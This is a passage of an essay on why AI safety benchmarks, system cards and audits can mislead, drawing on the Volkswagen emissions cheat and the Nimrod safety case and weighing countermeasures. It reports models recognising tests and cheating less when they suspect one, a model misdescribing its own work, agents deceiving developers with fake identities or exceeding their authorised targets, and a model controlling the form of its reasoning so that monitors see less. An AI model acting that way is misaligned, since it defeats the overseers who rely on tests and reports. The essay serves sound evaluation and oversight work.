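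A safety score reflects both how safe a model is and other things, such as its familiarity with the style of question. Suppose a developer needs nine more points to pass, and a month of real safety work adds one point while a month of practice on similar questions adds three. The developer can pass after nine months of safety work or three months of practice, and the auditor sees the same score either way.

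The score can mislead even if nobody practises. Suppose a company trains twenty equally safe versions of a model, tests each one once, and releases the highest scorer. If the test's random error has a standard deviation of two points, the published score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Few researchers guard against this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

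Many safety benchmarks also mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of models' results on ordinary ability tests into one capability score and found that around half of the safety benchmarks tracked it closely. MT-Bench, which developers used as a test of alignment, had a correlation of 0.79 with the capability score, where 1 would mean that the two ranked the models identically. The ability tests' average correlation with one another was lower, at about 0.68.

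A developer could therefore train a bigger model, do no extra safety work and still report better safety scores. That would be welcome if the bigger model were more truthful, but it wouldn't show that the developer takes more care than its rivals. The more capable models also knew more about biological weapons, which makes them more dangerous, and they were no better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

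A later paper, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Rankings on BBQ, a common test of bias, looked more like rankings on reasoning tests than like those on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias test whose results companies publish with a new model.

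Sometimes the scoring rule is the problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score, called F1, has no direct reward for recognising a safe record. If a share p of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores:

F1 = 2p ÷ (1 + p)

In R-Judge, p is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.69. That beats five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

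AgentHarm, another benchmark in the study, measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models, got the best safety score. The score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a model can look safe because it is bad at the task.

### Tests that the product can recognise

Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, and only then switched on the full emissions controls. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

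Volkswagen's diesel cars would have kept passing laboratory tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable equipment to three diesel cars, two of them Volkswagens, and driving them on ordinary roads. Both Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit. The company blamed technical problems for more than a year, then confessed when regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

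Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that recognised the test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it thought they were testing it and would prefer them to be honest about it. Anthropic called this an urgent sign that its test scenarios needed to be more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) give figures for newer models.

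| Model | Setting | What the testers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Anthropic's automated tests | The model said it suspected a test | About 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) | Anthropic's automated audit | Signals inside the model linked test awareness to a choice it made | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Apollo Research's tests | The model's reasoning mentioned being tested | 41% to 51% |
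| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | OpenAI's replay of its own staff's coding tasks | The model's reasoning mentioned being tested | 9.6% |

The testers counted different things, so the rows don't show which company's models notice tests most often. But where testers used the same method on successive models, the share rose. Anthropic's figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, and Apollo's was 28% for GPT-5.5.

It matters more whether a model behaves differently once it suspects it is being tested, and cheema complains that Anthropic reported neither the size nor the direction of any such effect in Mythos 5.2. The clearest experiment is a small one by peralice (2026), described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Given a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour,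 it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

Other evidence is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The two groups of episodes may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspecting a test on outcomes. In one episode, a model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation and that refusing might be correct, but carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

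Testers mostly find out whether a model suspects it is being tested by reading its reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control the form of its written reasoning far better than its predecessor. In passages of roughly 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), it followed instructions about form 61% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor. A model that reveals less of its reasoning could recognise a test without readers noticing.

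OpenAI accepts that testers can treat a test the model has recognised much like one whose answers it saw in training. Apollo, which had three days with Astra, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed weren't substantial evidence either way. Anthropic had concluded something similar about Claude Haiku 4.5, in a passage Willison (2025) quotes. Anthropic withheld the full results of scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had recognised all three as tests. Withholding them was more honest than publishing a good score, but it left outsiders with less evidence.

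*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that developers must restrict their safety claims once they know that testing changes a model's behaviour. In an announcement, "the model doesn't sabotage its developer's work" would become the much less impressive "the model didn't sabotage work in tests it could probably recognise".

### Narrowing the question

Companies also narrow claims without saying so. The public wants to know whether a model will attack people if it gets access to the internet. No test can settle that, so the company tests something narrower, such as whether the model attacks a planted target in one simulation. The substitution may be reasonable, but passing that test doesn't show that the model won't attack people once it has internet access.

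Many AI safety benchmarks are narrow. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed about 210 benchmarks and found that 68% relied on single exchanges with a model. Yet companies now sell agents that work for hours. Only 38% of the benchmarks drew their definitions from an established framework, regulation or social standard.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a new test based on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The previous model went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra did so 0% of the time. In a different simulation of the same kind of danger, run by UK AISI, Astra took malicious actions, such as creating fake identities to deceive software developers, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, the number fell to two in 500.

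All these figures can be accurate, because they measure different things. Astra also often suspected that UK AISI's environment was simulated, so the 12% may overstate the real-world rate. OpenAI deserves credit for printing the institute's result in the system card, but a customer who read only the announcement would have seen the zero instead.

Auditors have their own reasons to narrow a question, since a small, precise one takes less work to answer and is harder to get wrong. They usually agree the scope with the company before work starts. An auditor could make the narrowing visible by putting the broad question at the top of the report and listing what the tests left out.

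### An aircraft that was safe on paper

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Eighteen months earlier, the manufacturer had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet that took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 (*Normalisation of Deviance*, London Review of Books). *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry, concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

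Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, later wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that nobody at the aircraft's home base helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

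The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a "tickbox" exercise, according to the inquiry summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Anthropic relies partly on similar reasoning when it cites experience with earlier models as evidence about new ones.

Audits did not solve this problem. Haddon-Cave found that auditors of military safety cases tended to examine the process rather than the substance. An earlier inquiry into a rail crash had heard complaints that auditors checked paperwork and rarely asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

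In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave a general account of how scrutiny becomes box-ticking. Auditing had spread through British hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't easily judge whether a hospital gives good care, so they check whether it has a system for controlling quality. Power called this the control of control. He thought it was often a ritual that reassured people, and that when an audit failed, the usual response was more auditing.

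Power described two ways auditing goes wrong. In the first, decoupling, an organisation sets up a department to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. An AI company would be doing this if its policy staff wrote risk reports that its research managers never opened. In the second, colonisation, the audit distorts the organisation's real work, as when researchers choose projects because they will look good in the next report.

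Power's theory explains bad audits better than it predicts which audits will be bad. The trial in Gujarat showed that better incentives can make auditors report more honestly. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the armed forces write them instead of outside firms, with a major part for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. This is compatible with independent review if outsiders then look for flaws in the cases.

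A reviewer can check whether an AI company uses its documents by asking for a decision that would have gone differently without them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the RSP, offers some evidence of this kind. He says that when staff considered weakening a safeguard, somebody often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update to the company's published safeguards report. This effect is modest, but it seems to be larger than any the Nimrod safety case had.

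### The argument that rules distort safety work

Karnofsky also argues that the earlier policy distorted Anthropic's safety work, much as Power's theory would predict. When people think a rule is unreasonable, he says, they may try hard to follow its wording and forget its purpose. Anthropic's security rules focused the company's attention on stopping thieves from copying model weights. He worries that it may have neglected many dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

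Karnofsky's more serious complaint is that he felt enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, because crossing a high threshold could have forced a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He thinks companies do better with goals that are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner does better aiming for a personal record than a world record.

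This argument would excuse dropping every binding rule, because any rule that could stop a profitable release gives staff a reason to decide that it doesn't apply. A critic in a forum debate predicted that Anthropic would abandon any safeguard that delayed a model by months, and said that safeguards that never cause a delay won't be enough. A defender replied that Anthropic is helping to build the outside reviews and laws that could bind everyone. That may be true, but nothing else binds Anthropic in the meantime.

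Karnofsky's account has some support. He says he began pressing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, which would mean he didn't invent the argument at the last minute. He also expected risk reports to be more honest once they had no automatic consequences. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in August, which fits his theory, but it did so after well-known, embarrassing incidents had made the old rating hard to defend.

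Anthropic could have kept the rule and removed much of the pressure on its staff by letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky has explained that the company was wary of outside review because it can't easily argue back in public if a reviewer reaches an unreasonable conclusion from secret evidence. A second reviewer with the same access would reduce this problem.

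### Countermeasures and how companies could get round them

Reviewers can run unannounced tests to make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. They can use an ordinary customer account, change the scenarios each time and publish old ones only after retiring them. But results from changing tests are hard to compare from year to year, and realistic tests can be dangerous, as UK AISI's July test of Claude Mythos 5 showed. A developer could also train its model on thousands of similar scenarios until the model recognises that type of scenario. OpenAI partly guards against this in its jailbreak tests by having an attacking model that it did not use in training write half of the prompts.

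Tests that replay real work are harder for a model to recognise. OpenAI gave Astra 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had earlier given to other models, and recorded 34 serious instances of misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the previous model. When another AI was shown a real record alongside Astra's replay and had to pick the real one, it chose the replay 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Replays of customers' tasks would raise privacy problems, and the company would still choose which tasks to include. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research group Transluce, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that sampling what a model already does doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems.

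Fixed criteria miss problems that nobody anticipated, so a reviewer also needs freedom to look beyond them. When an automated grader accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, peralice at first blamed the grader because the model's explanations sounded honest. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions. Open-ended work like this takes skilled people a lot of time, and two reviewers may disagree. A persuasive company can also win a reviewer over. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, warns that auditors who are given desks at a company and invited to Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends.

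Published dissent lets readers see that disagreement. If three out of four reviewers accept a safety case, the fourth can explain what the others missed. Apollo's doubts about its own results appear in OpenAI's system card, where they qualify OpenAI's good news. Including dissent makes a report longer and more confusing, and puts the dissenter's career at some risk. A company can weaken the effect by inviting only reviewers who will raise minor objections, or by announcing the good news and leaving the dissent deep in the report.

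A second reviewer can repeat part of the first one's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If the second reviewer re-checks a random 20% of an audit's claims, an auditor who let through ten false claims has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked, but an auditor who let through only one has a 20% chance. Random checks therefore discourage habitual carelessness more than a single crucial lie, so the second reviewer should always re-check the claims on which the conclusion depends. Re-checking those claims can nearly double the cost of the most important work. A second review also achieves nothing if the second reviewer trusts the first. The Nimrod Review found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, supported the manufacturer's work without having read its reports.

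If auditors had to pay for negligent work, they would have a reason not to be too lenient, and they would probably read the reports more carefully. But AI has only a handful of capable reviewers, and liability could put some of them out of business. A non-profit such as METR couldn't pay for even a small catastrophe. Accounting went from five giant firms to four in 2002, when Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors charged it over its work for Enron. Auditors who fear being sued also write longer disclaimers, answer narrower questions and prefer checklists, because a completed checklist is a good defence in court. Lawmakers could limit these effects by making auditors liable for misstating what they checked, but not for honest judgements that turn out to be wrong.

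An expiry date would stop an approval from remaining in force after its evidence is out of date. The Nimrod's operators kept postponing its retirement while the aircraft aged. AI systems change much faster, so an approval might last six months, or until the company retrains the model or gives it a new tool. Reviews would cost more, and customers could suddenly lose a service because a reviewer was late. Companies would probably ask for automatic extensions, copy most of the old safety case into the new one, or split a big change into updates too small to trigger a review. A reviewer could counter this splitting by judging all the changes since the previous approval together.

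### Precise rules and broad judgement

The first two failures mainly affect precise rules. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has broken a rule such as "the model must refuse 99% of these requests", but the company also knows exactly what it has to do to pass and which dangers it can ignore.

A reviewer who must judge whether a model is "safe enough" can respond to dangers that a rule leaves out, such as a new trick or an odd result. But outsiders can't easily tell a good judgement from one that favours the company, so the company has a strong incentive to choose, befriend or wear down the reviewer. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the plan to put evaluators among a company's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

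One way to combine rules with a reviewer's judgement is to let the reviewer fail a company that meets the rules, but never pass one that breaks them. Suppose the rules wrongly pass 30% of unsafe models, and so does an honest reviewer. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of unsafe models get through both. If the company captures the reviewer completely, the figure rises to 30%, the same as with rules alone. A captured reviewer who could override the rules would let every unsafe model through.

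Requiring a model to satisfy both the rules and the reviewer causes more false alarms. If each independently passes 90% of safe models, only 81% of safe models would pass both. Karnofsky would object that some rules will be badly chosen and will hold up good models needlessly, and he would sometimes be right. The company therefore needs a way to correct a bad rule, but it shouldn't be able to do so the week before the rule would stop a release. It could give six months' public notice before loosening any rule and have an outside reviewer publish an opinion on the change. A company could still get around this by announcing early that it plans to loosen every rule, but outsiders would then have six months to object.
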